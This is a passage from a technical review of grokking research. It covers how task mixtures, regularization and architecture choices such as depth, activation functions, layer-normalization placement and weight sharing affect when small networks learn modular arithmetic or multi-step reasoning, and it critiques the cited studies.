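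The Fourier algorithm may explain why these tasks didn't help each other. A number's angle depends on the number itself for addition but on its exponent (the relabeling described earlier) for multiplication, so the network has to build two unrelated arrangements. This explanation also fits the finding by Both and colleagues that products don't help with sums when the modulus is prime.

Weaker weight decay delayed generalization, as in single-task training. With two tasks, the time to generalize rose from about 13,000 steps at λ = 1 to 98,000 at λ = 0.1. That corresponds to an exponent of about −0.87, between the −0.64 that Kataria measured and Pracher and colleagues' −1. With three tasks, the time rose about tenfold. Without weight decay, no network generalized within its limit of 50,000 to 250,000 steps, though softmax collapse could have contributed.

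Xu reports that multiplication generalizes first, then x² + y², then addition. This order is clear only with three tasks at λ = 1, where one network learned multiplication at step 17,900 and addition at step 30,500. With two tasks, the average gap at λ = 1 was 200 steps, but times varied by more than 2,000 steps between seeds. At λ = 0.1, addition generalized first on average. The order also doesn't reflect how hard the operations are on their own. Addition and multiplication took about equally long in Xu's single-task runs, and in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) the delay was 3,320 steps for multiplication and 960 for addition.

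The finished networks were fragile. When Xu scaled all the weight changes since the start of training up or down by 5%, accuracy fell to chance. Setting the smaller half of the changes to zero had the same effect, even though the remaining half contained 99.3% of the total squared change.

Most of the weights' movement during training lies along a few directions, and Xu also tried weakening the part of each gradient that points outside them. Weakening it by 1% delayed generalization by roughly 30%, and weakening it by 7% delayed it by 203% with two tasks and 124% with three. At 10%, neither network generalized, which Xu describes as a sharp threshold. But these networks may just have needed more steps, since those at 7% generalized late in training, at about step 42,600 of 50,000 and step 56,000 of 60,000. The experiment also used only one seed.

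Xu concludes that training on three tasks makes the solution more fragile than training on two. The longer delays with two tasks are evidence against this. The evidence for it is that the two-task network generalized again when Xu weakened the outside part by 50%, while the three-task network never recovered. Neither result establishes whether networks trained on one task are less fragile.

### Adding answers that can only be stored

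Huang and colleagues tested the opposite kind of mixture in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*. They trained transformers on 3,000 addition problems modulo 113 and 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction problems with random answers. A network can learn the addition rule but has to memorize every subtraction answer.

The added task prevented small networks from generalizing on addition. Held-out accuracy stayed near zero until the network was about 1,570 times larger than one that generalized when trained on addition alone. Doubling the number of random answers hardly changed this threshold.

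Huang and colleagues attribute the result to competition between circuits. Unlike with addition, the network can't switch to a more efficient rule for the random answers, so it has to keep its memorizing circuit. It can use spare parameters to build the addition circuit only when its capacity far exceeds what the stored answers need.

To test this, they split the middle layer of each transformer block into two parts, one processing only addition and the other only the random answers. The split networks generalized on addition at much smaller sizes. This supports the idea that the two tasks interfere when they share weights, but it doesn't show that a lack of capacity is the cause. If capacity were the main limit, 6,000 random answers should have required a noticeably larger network than 3,000.

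The factor of 1,570 is also a rough figure. The networks ranged from one layer of width 64 to eight layers of width 1,024, and by a simple parameter count the largest was about 1,600 times the size of the smallest. The factor therefore seems to span the whole range tested, with the best of three runs counted at each size. The addition task was also close to failing from the start, because its 3,000 pairs are about the critical dataset size for a network of width 64 in the same paper. A small disturbance could have pushed the network back into memorization. With more addition pairs, the random answers might do much less harm.

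### Arithmetic and capital cities

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, combined arithmetic with real facts. Their transformers read and wrote single characters. The arithmetic data contained all additions and subtractions of two digits except 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5, which served as the held-out set. The facts were 50 sentences about capital cities. They asked each network every held-out question ten times:

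| Parameters | Held-out arithmetic, trained on arithmetic | Capitals, trained on facts | Held-out arithmetic, trained on both | Capitals, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8% | 0 of 40 | 2% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 88% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

(The parameter counts are for the arithmetic networks. The others were slightly larger.)

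Barron and White conclude that small networks find rules because they can't store the answers, and that learning facts suppresses rule-finding. The pattern stayed the same when they gave all networks the same weight decay and no dropout. Training the largest network on arithmetic for 1.5 million steps didn't help it find the rules.

However, the experiment is weak evidence about joint training. The three larger networks had already failed on the held-out problems when they trained on arithmetic alone, so adding facts could not make them worse. The smallest network did get worse, but it also solved only 31% of the additions and 39% of the subtractions it had trained on. It was probably too small for the combined data.

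The smallest network's success is also limited. It is based on only four problems, and Barron and White evaluated each network every 250 steps, including on the held-out problems, and reported its best score. On problems with numbers up to 19, the same network solved none of the additions and only 4.75% of the subtractions. They call this "narrow extrapolation" rather than generalization.

### When rules and stored facts can coexist

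In a theoretical model, a network can store facts and still learn a rule. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies data in which a simple rule gives most of the labels and the rest are random "facts". A good learner has to apply the rule to new inputs and recall the facts.

A linear model can't do both well, because it has no way to treat one input as an exception. Kernel regression can, because it predicts from the similarity ρ between a new input and each training input. For the kernels in this model, the outcome depends on only two numbers, μ₁ and μ⋆, and the simplest example is

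K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ².

Two different random inputs with many dimensions have a similarity ρ close to 0, while an input compared with itself has a similarity of 1. At ρ = 0.05, the ρ² in the second term is only 0.0025, so that term matters mainly when the model sees a training input again. The model can therefore store a fact in the second term without disturbing other answers, while the first term represents the rule.

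In this model, weaker regularization always improves recall of the facts, but an intermediate strength is usually best for learning the rule. Farné and colleagues worked through a case with 10% facts, in which a kernel based on ReLU recalled nearly all the facts and still applied the rule well, but one based on a smoother function could not do both. In experiments with images, deeper networks that learned their own features did both more easily.

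These results fit the largest networks in Huang and colleagues' experiment, as well as Doshi and colleagues' networks, which memorized wrong labels and followed the addition rule at the same time. Unrelated facts are thus an obstacle to learning rules, but one that spare capacity and separate weights can remove. However, the theory describes only the solution at the end of training, and its rule is much simpler than modular addition.

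### Many tasks from one family

A mixture can also contain thousands of versions of the same task. The network can then store each version or learn a procedure that covers all of them. Researchers study which of these happens through in-context learning, in which a network infers a task from examples in its input without changing its weights.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained a network on linear regression tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list w of eight numbers. The network saw up to 16 examples, each with an input x and the answer w·x plus noise, and had to predict the next answer. The task for each training sequence came from a fixed pool of M tasks.

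Two ideal strategies bracket what the network can do:

- The memorizing strategy keeps a list of all M tasks, checks how well each one explains the examples, and averages them with the best-fitting tasks weighted most heavily. It has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks.
- The general strategy is ridge regression, which computes (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy from the example inputs X, their answers y and the noise variance σ². It ignores the pool and works equally well on new tasks.

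With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers closely matched the memorizing strategy and failed on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, they moved toward ridge regression. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), training on more sequences per task brought the transformers closer to the memorizing strategy and made them worse on new tasks. Above the threshold, it brought them closer to ridge regression, even though the memorizing strategy would have given a lower training loss.

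The threshold depended on the network and the training. It rose to about 2¹⁶ for tasks with 32 numbers but was only 2¹¹ to 2¹² for a smaller transformer. Making small transformers wider or deeper raised it, presumably because they could then store more tasks. Stronger weight decay lowered it, so weight decay discourages memorization, as task diversity does, but the networks' predictions also became less accurate.

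Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold stayed in place when they trained a small transformer four times as long, but later work suggests it may not be permanent. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that networks above the threshold keep approaching both the general strategy and the memorizing one, and that in some settings they approach the memorizing one faster. With enough training, they might end up memorizing.

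*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes two thresholds in the number of tasks that could reconcile these findings. The lower threshold arises because memorizing takes longer as the number of tasks grows, while the general circuit takes about the same time to form. The higher one probably comes from limited capacity to encode and retrieve tasks. Between the two, a network could learn the general procedure first and later shift toward using stored tasks. Above the higher threshold, it could not store all the tasks however long it trained.

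The spread of the training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied both, measuring the spread as an angle. With few tasks, networks only memorized. With many tasks in a narrow range, they handled new tasks from that range but not from outside it. They generalized beyond it once the spread reached about 120°, and this threshold stayed the same for different depths and numbers of dimensions.

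Two theoretical papers reproduce the basic transition in simpler models. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on new tasks rises during training when the pool of training tasks is small and falls steadily when it is large. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) finds that task diversity somewhat reduces a model's accuracy on its training tasks if its features are fixed, but mainly improves performance on new tasks if the model learns its features.

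### Learning modular tasks from examples

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) found a similar transition in modular arithmetic. Each task was a formula ax + by modulo 29, with 29² = 841 possible choices of a and b. A transformer saw up to 32 examples of x, y and the answer, but never a or b.

With few training tasks, a six-layer network could at best recognize which of them it was given. With about 256 or more, it also solved formulas it had never trained on. Its accuracy on the training tasks fell at the same time, which suggests that it had switched methods. At exactly 256 tasks, accuracy on new formulas rose and later declined, as expected for a network between the two proposed thresholds. A four-layer network kept some of its ability to solve new formulas until the end of training.

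He, Doshi and colleagues identified two procedures in the networks:

- *Ratio matching* looks for an example that is a multiple of the question. If (1, 2) gives 5, then (3, 6) gives 15.
- *Modular regression* combines several examples. If (1, 2) gives 5 and (3, 1) gives 9, then (4, 3) gives 14.

Modular regression is far more powerful than ratio matching. Apart from (0, 0), the possible inputs fall into 30 groups whose members are multiples of one another, and ratio matching works only if an example comes from the same group as the question. With ten random examples, this happens about 29% of the time. Modular regression needs only two examples from different groups, because the task has two unknowns. Two-layer networks relied on ratio matching, while four-layer networks switched to modular regression when they had enough examples.

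Training on more tasks changed the networks' internal solution as well as their score. The networks that solved new formulas had arranged the numbers in circles, ordered by their exponents. In networks trained on fewer tasks, these circles were distorted or missing.

To get this result, each batch had to contain every training task equally often, because the networks learned none of the tasks when the batches were random. The training tasks also came in structured groups of four. Task diversity favors the general procedure but doesn't guarantee that the optimizer will find it.

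### Which mixtures help

Training on a mixture of tasks helps most when an easy task leads the network to a representation that a harder task can use, or when there are too many related tasks to store separately. Combining operations that need unrelated representations slows learning, and training on arbitrary answers can prevent a network with little spare capacity from learning the rule. The evidence for this last effect is the weakest, since it comes mainly from one experiment near the critical dataset size.

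Repeating that experiment with correct subtraction answers would help explain its result. The network would have just as many extra problems to learn, but it could use the same angles for addition and subtraction. By the efficiency argument, a much smaller network should then generalize. The failure of Both and colleagues with the alternating sum suggests that it might not, because neither task would make the shared angles easier to find.

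## Depth, width and other choices of architecture

A network's architecture affects which solutions it can represent and how easily training finds them, even though it adds no penalty to the loss. A small network may not be able to memorize every training answer. If a layer already does part of the calculation, as the built-in minimum does in He, Jenne and colleagues' shortest-path network, the network has less of the rule to learn. If a network uses the same weights at several steps, whatever it learns for one step is available at the others.

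### Network size and the start of grokking

A network that is too small to store the training answers has to find something shorter, but a network with plenty of room may still learn the rule first. In their experiments on modular division, Song and Ye also measured the size at which memorization starts to win. Their two-layer transformers stored about 0.785 bits of random data for each additional parameter. One answer out of V possibilities takes log₂V bits, so storing N answers requires roughly

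P = N log₂V / 0.785 parameters.

For p = 113, there are 6,328 training answers of about 6.85 bits each, which requires about 55,000 parameters. Yet networks well above this size still generalized without a delay. The reason, as described earlier, is that memorizing can take longer than learning the rule. Song and Ye fitted a formula to each of the two times:

- epochs to generalize = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)
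- epochs to memorize = 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

Here f is again the share of capacity that the answers would fill. The constants in the second formula differ from those given earlier because this fit covers a narrower range of f. At p = 113, a network with 150,000 parameters would need about 170 epochs to generalize and 880 to memorize, so it would learn the rule first. With 400,000 parameters, it would need 57 epochs to generalize and 25 to memorize. The two times are equal at about 243,000 parameters, more than four times the number needed to store the answers.

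Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the measured crossing point had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began. But grokking typically began at a size about 32% below the crossing point.

The study also defines grokking very loosely, counting a network size as grokking if all ten seeds show any delay. At p = 113, networks with about 138,000 parameters qualified, even though the shortest of their ten delays was two epochs. The threshold therefore marks the size at which memorization first comes slightly before generalization, not the size at which the long delays seen in other experiments begin.

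Song and Ye measured training accuracy with dropout on, which makes a network appear to memorize later than it does. With dropout off, networks reached 99% accuracy on random data two to fourteen times sooner. Some networks that seemed to generalize at once may therefore have memorized their training data first.

The formulas also explain the predicted limit near p = 168. For a smaller prime, the two curves cross twice, and memorization is faster only for network sizes between the crossings. As p grows, the table takes more capacity to store, but the bigger networks that could store it also generalize sooner, so the crossings move closer together. They meet at the limit, which has a 95% interval of 149 to 193. Song and Ye still found five cases of consistent grokking at the primes 173, 181 and 191, so the formulas predicted the trend better than the exact limit. Song and Ye varied size mainly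 through width, and their tests of depth yielded only two usable comparisons.

### Depth

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) tested the effect of depth directly. They trained networks on a fifth of the addition table modulo 97, about 1,880 pairs, and counted the steps between 99% training accuracy and 99% held-out accuracy. Most of the networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which pass the input through a series of layers without attention.

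These MLPs add the learned vectors for the two numbers before the first layer, so 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 are the same input, and part of the rule is built into the architecture. In the baseline run, held-out accuracy stayed at about 19.9% for thousands of steps after memorization. Chance is only about 1%, although Manir and Rupa call this accuracy near chance. Memorization alone explains the 19.9%, because about a fifth of the held-out pairs appear in the training set in reverse order.

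For depth, they report:

| Hidden layers | Width | Runs that grokked | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 4 of 5 | 72,000 |
| 4 | 256 | 0 of 5 | none |
| 8, stabilized | 512 | 3 of 5 | 33,333 |

The eight-layer networks had layer normalization and residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. The mean for two layers is high because one run took 210,000 steps, while the other three took 20,000 to 32,000.

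Manir and Rupa conclude that deeper networks need this kind of stabilization to grok, but their later experiments contradict this. Four-layer MLPs of width 512 with no residual connections grokked in all five runs, with a mean delay of 45,600 steps. These runs used a lower weight decay (0.0005 instead of 0.002) and a higher learning rate (0.03 instead of 0.01). Depth alone therefore can't explain the failures.

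Too much weight decay most likely caused the failure. When Manir and Rupa raised the decay of the wider four-layer networks to 0.002, the strength used in the failed runs, these networks failed too, because they could no longer fit their training data. The four-layer networks in the depth experiment probably never memorized their data either. The paper attributes their failure to a memorizing solution that they could not escape, but it lists no step at which they fitted the data, and when the same settings fail again in a later experiment, it says that decay prevented memorization.

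Two layers may have coped with this decay better than four because of the activation function, GELU, which roughly halves small inputs. Two layers would then reduce a weak signal to about a quarter and four layers to about a sixteenth, unless larger weights made up for it, and weight decay discourages larger weights. Residual connections would let the signal avoid this loss, but the experiment can't confirm this explanation because the eight-layer networks were also wider and had layer normalization and gradient clipping.

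### How narrow is the useful range of weight decay?

Manir and Rupa call weight decay the dominant influence on grokking and say that it works only within a narrow range. Their evidence comes from four-layer MLPs of width 512, trained for up to 400,000 steps:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean delay, or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | Memorized only |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
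| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | Did not fit the training data |
| 0.005 | 0 of 3 | Did not fit the training data |

The upper limit is sharp, since doubling the best strength stopped the networks from learning at all. The lower limit seems to come from the length of training. Raising the decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut the delay by a factor of 8.7, close to the inverse proportionality that Pracher and colleagues found. At that rate, a network with a decay of 0.00001 would need about 2.5 million steps, six times as many as it was given.

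Transformers grokked over a wide range of strengths. They did so in all three runs at every strength Manir and Rupa tried from 0.1 to their maximum of 5, and failed only at 0.01.

The paper also says that transformers need 5,000 times as much weight decay as MLPs. That figure reflects the difference in optimizers more than the difference in architectures. The transformers used AdamW, which at a decay of 5 and a learning rate of 0.001 shrinks each weight by 0.5% per step. The MLPs used gradient descent with momentum, which adds 90% of each update to the next one. With a decay of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.03, the shrinkage from decay therefore builds up to about 0.03% per step. Measured by shrinkage per step, decay was about 17 times as strong for the transformers as for the MLPs.

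### Transformers against multilayer perceptrons

Manir and Rupa's summary says that the gap between transformers and MLPs nearly disappears under matched settings. The main text calls a larger gap the definitive one. Each mean below comes from five seeds, with the standard deviation after it:

| Task and decay | MLP delay | Transformer delay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, decay 0.0005 and 1 | 45,600 ± 5,550 | 50,800 ± 22,565 | 1.11 |
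| Addition, decay 0.001 and 5 | 26,800 ± 6,419 | 50,800 ± 38,745 | 1.90 |
| Multiplication, decay 0.001 and 5 | 24,800 ± 3,347 | 35,200 ± 17,470 | 1.42 |

The settings were not matched in any of these comparisons. The MLPs had four layers and the transformers one, and the optimizers differed throughout.

The second row is supposed to compare each architecture at its best decay. Manir and Rupa chose a decay of 5 for the transformer because three trial runs averaged only 24,000 steps. With five seeds the average was 50,800, the same as at a decay of 1, so raising the decay didn't help. The ratio rose only because the MLPs got faster. The remaining gap of 24,000 steps has a standard error of about 17,600, so it could easily be chance. The MLP does better in all three rows, but a convincing comparison would need the same optimizer for both architectures and many more seeds.

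In the finished networks, five frequencies held 98.5% of the strength of a transformer's lookup table, compared with about 75% in two MLPs. Manir and Rupa suggest that attention promotes sparsity. However, this comparison has only one run per network, and Sager and colleagues found that the training procedure can also change how a network distributes the Fourier algorithm.

### Activation functions

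An activation function is the nonlinear step that each neuron applies to its input. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, GELU is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh squeezes all values into the range from −1 to 1. Manir and Rupa compared the three in four-layer MLPs, with five seeds each. The table gives the number of runs that grokked and their mean delay:

| Setting | GELU | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
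| Addition, width 256, decay 0.002 | 0 | 2 (266,000) | 3 (242,667) |
| Addition, width 512, decay 0.0005 | 5 (45,600) | 5 (196,800) | 2 (188,000) |
| Multiplication, width 512, decay 0.001 | 5 (24,400) | 5 (93,200) | 3 (102,667) |

GELU was about four times as fast as ReLU on both tasks at the larger width, the study's most consistent result. The order reversed at width 256 with stronger decay, so a researcher who tried only one setting could have ranked GELU either best or worst.

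Manir and Rupa also tracked the root mean square of the weights in one run per setting. A GELU network generalized when this value had fallen to 0.0225, and a ReLU network when it had fallen to 0.0219. They conclude that the activation function controls how fast the weights shrink, but not how small they must become. They report a 6.9-fold difference in speed, but the GELU run in that comparison had twice the weight decay of the ReLU run. At equal weight decay, the delays were 54,000 and 180,000 steps, a factor of 3.3.

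With the same weight decay and learning rate, decay shrinks the weights at the same rate for both activation functions. If the ReLU network's weights shrank more slowly, the gradients from the training data must have counteracted the decay more, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The evidence for a common threshold is also thin. Among the five networks of width 512, the typical weight at generalization ranged from 0.016 to 0.025. Truong and colleagues found that holding the norm 10% higher roughly doubled the wait before generalization, so with a range this wide, other factors could matter too.

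### Where layer normalization goes

A small change inside a transformer can matter more than the choice between a transformer and an MLP. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) trained Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer on the same task, changing only the position of layer normalization. The model generalized fastest when they normalized the input to the MLP layer, which follows attention. Normalizing the input to attention alone helped only slightly.

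The effect of normalization in attention can depend on which inputs are normalized. Queries and keys determine how much weight each position gets, and values are the information that attention passes on. When Singh and colleagues normalized only the values, the network generalized much sooner. When they normalized only the queries and keys, it did not generalize within 10,000 epochs and did worse than a network with no normalization.

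They trace the benefit of normalization to the length of the vectors that enter the MLP layer. In a network without normalization, they rescaled these vectors to length 1 at each stage of training and measured the loss on the training set. Rescaling raised the loss sharply while the network was memorizing, but much less once it generalized. Memorized answers therefore depend on vector length, while the Fourier algorithm relies more on direction. Normalization removes most of the information about length, which makes memorizing harder.

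Normalizing queries and keys made attention concentrate on fewer positions. This is a handicap when adding two numbers, because the network has to combine information from both. The evidence is correlational, and longer training might have changed the outcome.

The other main variants all ended up with clear periodic patterns in their lookup tables. So the position of layer normalization affected how long they took to learn, but not the kind of rule they learned.

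### Reusing weights in two-step reasoning

For tasks that apply the same knowledge more than once, architecture can determine how broadly the learned rule generalizes. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to combine two facts. For instance, "the performer of *Imagine* is John Lennon" and "the spouse of John Lennon is Yoko Ono" together imply that the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is Yoko Ono. The network had to answer without writing out the intermediate name.

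The 40,000 stored facts were artificial, with 20 for each of 2,000 entities. The training set contained all of them, along with many inferred facts that each combined two stored ones. However, 5% of the stored facts were not used in any of these inferred facts.

An eight-layer transformer trained on 7.2 inferred facts per stored fact fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got at most 9.2% of new combinations of facts right. After about 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all new combinations right if the underlying facts had appeared in other combinations during training. The remaining 5% of facts had not, and the model still failed on combinations of them after 2 million steps.

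#### The ratio of inferred to stored facts

Wang and colleagues explain the grokking by comparing the efficiency of two circuits, one that memorizes and one that applies the rule. With 7.2 inferred facts for each stored fact, memorizing them all takes 8.2 items per stored fact. The rule takes at most two, because the network keeps one copy of a fact for the first lookup and another for the second. At a ratio of 18, memorizing takes 19 items, while the rule still takes at most two. As this account predicts, networks generalized faster at higher ratios. At 18, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data.

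Adding more entities at a fixed ratio didn't change the number of epochs needed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters, not its size, and present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size. The two ideas are more compatible than that suggests, because the rule for modular addition covers an extra pair without storing anything more, while each new entity here brings 20 new facts that any solution has to store.

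#### Why the unused facts fail

To find out why the remaining 5% failed, Wang and colleagues replaced internal values in the network and observed which replacements changed the answer. The lower layers look up the first fact and identify the intermediate entity by layer 5, and the upper layers then look up the second fact. Training creates pressure to store a copy of a fact in the upper layers only if the fact is the second step of some training example. The network has learned to combine facts, but it fails when the second step needs a fact that its upper layers don't store.

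Results on a different task support this explanation. When the same kind of network had to compare two entities, for example by age, it succeeded even with facts it had never used in a comparison. It looked up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact.

To supply the missing copy, Wang and colleagues made the last four layers use the same weights as the first four, so that both lookups could use the same facts. The network then learned to combine the previously unused facts, though much more slowly than the others. Larger networks without this sharing learned faster but still failed to combine those facts.

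#### Looped transformers

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) took weight sharing further on the same task by running one block of four layers repeatedly, feeding its output back in as input. With a single pass, the network failed on facts it had never combined. With two passes it succeeded after about 7,000 epochs, and with four after about 2,000.

An ordinary eight-layer transformer does as much computation as two passes through four layers, but it never answered any of these questions correctly, so the extra computation is not why two passes help. It found the intermediate entity but failed at the second lookup, as Wang and colleagues' explanation predicts.

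Looped networks can also handle longer chains. Kohli and colleagues trained them on a smaller set of 2,000 facts, starting with two-step chains and adding a step whenever accuracy reached 95%. A network trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 steps. With more passes after training, it followed chains of up to 24. A network trained with a varying number of passes needed over 1.3 million updates to learn chains of up to four steps, but relatively few more to reach 19.

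More passes don't always help. The correct answer's lead over the closest wrong answer grew at first and then shrank with every further pass, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. Longer chains had a smaller lead to begin with. Varying the number of passes during training slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

Two other studies qualify these results. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) finds that generalizing the second lookup depends on training with particular kinds of combinations. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that, on familiar kinds of data, a weight-sharing transformer follows the same reasoning path before and after grokking. It also reports that a network can grok without forming a generalizing circuit and can form one without grokking. Late generalization alone therefore doesn't show how such a network reaches its answers.

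### The Clock and the Pizza

Even when every network generalizes, the architecture may affect which algorithm it learns. The Clock, the Fourier algorithm described at the start, has to multiply coordinates of the two numbers. Attention can do this, because the weight it gives to one position depends on the input. Zhong and colleagues asked what happens when attention can't multiply. They fixed the attention weights so that both numbers always counted equally, and the network learned the Pizza instead:

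1. It places a and b on a circle, as the Clock does.
2. It averages the two points. The average lies inside the circle, on the line that runs through the center at the angle halfway between a and b.
3. It doubles the angle of that line, which gives the angle of a + b. ReLU neurons can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.
4. It compares the result with each candidate answer.

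In the earlier example of 5 + 4 modulo 7, the average of the two points lies at 231.4°. Doubling that angle gives 462.9°, the same angle that the Clock reaches by addition.

The Pizza is less confident about numbers on opposite sides of the circle because their average is close to the center, which makes its direction hard to read. Modulo 7, the average of 0 and 3 is only 0.22 from the center at frequency 1, but 0.90 at frequency 2, where the two numbers are close together. A Pizza network therefore depends on several circles. Zhong and colleagues' example got 32.8% of sums right with only its strongest circle and 91.4% with three. A Clock network got 100% with three.

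Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. One-layer transformers learned the Pizza algorithm when attention was mostly constant and the Clock algorithm when it was mostly ordinary. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the Clock. They suggest this is because extra width makes the other layers more powerful, while each attention weight remains a single number.

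These results cover only networks whose lookup tables formed nearly perfect circles. That was true of 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The test for circles is strict, so some of the excluded networks may have formed noisier circles. Still, deeper networks seem less likely to learn the textbook form of the Fourier algorithm.

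Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who consider the Clock and the Pizza a single algorithm, found a clearer effect of architecture when they compared two kinds of MLP. One adds the vectors for a and b at the input, and the other places them side by side. The neurons for each frequency traced out the same flat disc in the first kind as in Clock and Pizza networks, but in the second they traced out a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the two angles separate.

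The difference comes from the phases of each neuron's two input waves. If both waves have the same phase, the neuron responds most strongly when a and b are close together on the circle. The activations of a group of such neurons form a disc, whereas independent phases produce a torus. The disc is a flattened torus, and the flattening makes opposite points hard to tell apart. The MLP with side-by-side inputs avoids this problem, and its neurons respond about equally strongly to all pairs.

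Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90% of the table with very little weight decay, conditions that do little to favor memorization. Their results therefore concern what form of rule the network learns rather than whether it learns a rule or stores answers. That form depended more on whether the network added its inputs together or kept them separate than on whether its attention was fixed or learned.

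## Whether the favored solution is easier to interpret

A network that has learned a rule can still be very hard to read. People who call a network interpretable can mean at least four things:

- *Known algorithm*: researchers can write down the procedure, and it accounts for the network's outputs.
- *Few features*: the network works with a small number of ingredients, such as frequencies.
- *Few neurons*: a small part of the network does the work.
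- *Single-purpose neurons*: each neuron does one recognizable thing.

The same change to training can improve one of these and worsen another.

### Frequencies under weight decay and dropout

Nanda and colleagues measured the periodic structure in all their transformers that generalized. The Gini coefficients below show how much the strength of the lookup table, or of the map from neurons to logits, is concentrated in a few frequencies. The last column gives the share of variance in the logits explained by the cosine terms of the Fourier algorithm.

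| Networks | Gini, lookup table | Gini, neurons to logits | Key frequencies | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, one layer, p = 113 | 0.62–0.80 | 0.77–0.91 | 2–5 | 63.9%–99.0% |
| Weight decay, one layer, p = 53 or 109 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.68–0.86 | 3–5 | 88.5%–98.5% |
| Weight decay, two layers | 0.55–0.68 | 0.71–0.80 | 3–5 | 84.0%–91.8% |
| Dropout 0.5, one layer | 0.20–0.26 | 0.49–0.56 | 5–7 | 86.1%–89.4% |
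| Dropout 0.2, one layer | 0.19–0.20 | 0.45–0.46 | 8–9 | 71.3%–74.2% |

The networks trained with a dropout rate of 0.5 generalize almost perfectly, and two of the three have a lower held-out loss than any weight-decay network in the table. The cosine terms also explain these networks' logits about as well as they explain the logits of the two-layer networks with weight decay. So the dropout networks seem to use the known algorithm, but their lookup tables are far less sparse.

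The number of key frequencies poorly predicts the other measures. One of the dropout networks used five, as many as Nanda and colleagues' main network, but its lookup table had a Gini coefficient of only 0.20. The table probably contains many waves that hardly affect the answer. The network with the fewest key frequencies, two, was trained with weight decay, and the cosine terms explained less of its logits than of any other network's.

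Nanda and colleagues suggest two reasons why dropout leaves the lookup table less sparse. One is that the networks may not have trained for long enough, since dropout seems to slow grokking. The other is that dropout requires redundancy. The networks trained with a dropout rate of 0.5 reached very low losses, so they had learned the task, but they may not have removed everything they didn't need. Redundancy doesn't fully explain the result, because a network can add spare neurons at the frequencies it already uses.

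A third possible reason is that the dropout networks had no weight decay to steadily shrink the lookup table's initial random patterns. In the main weight-decay run, the Gini coefficients jumped during cleanup, just as the weight norm dropped. Training with both dropout and weight decay would help separate these explanations.

### The same algorithm in more neurons

Sager and colleagues changed how many neurons carry out the Fourier algorithm. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on 60% of the addition table modulo 31. To measure how evenly the first hidden layer shares the work, they took the norm aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights and computed the participation

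PR = (Σaⱼ)² / (n Σaⱼ²),

where n is the number of neurons. Multiplying PR by n gives the effective number of neurons. If four neurons have norms of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the effective number is 2. If the norms are 3, 1, 0 and 0, it is 1.6, because one neuron dominates.

With ordinary training, the effective number of neurons was about 154 of 256, and about 84 neurons had almost no outgoing weight. Sager and colleagues then rescaled the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights at every step, making the gradients equal in size without changing their directions. This raised the effective number to 254, while training loss and total weight norm changed by at most a few percent.

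The change made the networks easier to read in one sense and harder in others:

| | Ordinary training | Equalized gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of neurons | 154 | 254 |
| Share of a neuron's input pattern at its strongest frequency | 67% | 88% |
| Held-out accuracy with all 15 frequencies | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Held-out accuracy with only the top six frequencies | 86% | 69% |
| Logit variance that the Fourier algorithm explains | 57% | 42% |

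Each neuron came closer to doing one thing, but the network used more neurons and depended on more frequencies. The result in the last row doesn't hold in general. In networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, the Fourier algorithm explained 66% of the variance after ordinary training and 90% after equalized training.

Shares of 42% and 57% are much lower than the 95% that Nanda and colleagues found in their main network. Still, when Sager and colleagues fitted the cosine terms to the logits on training pairs and answered using only those terms, they got every held-out pair right. The unexplained part also differed between sets of starting weights, so it was probably not a second algorithm that the networks shared.

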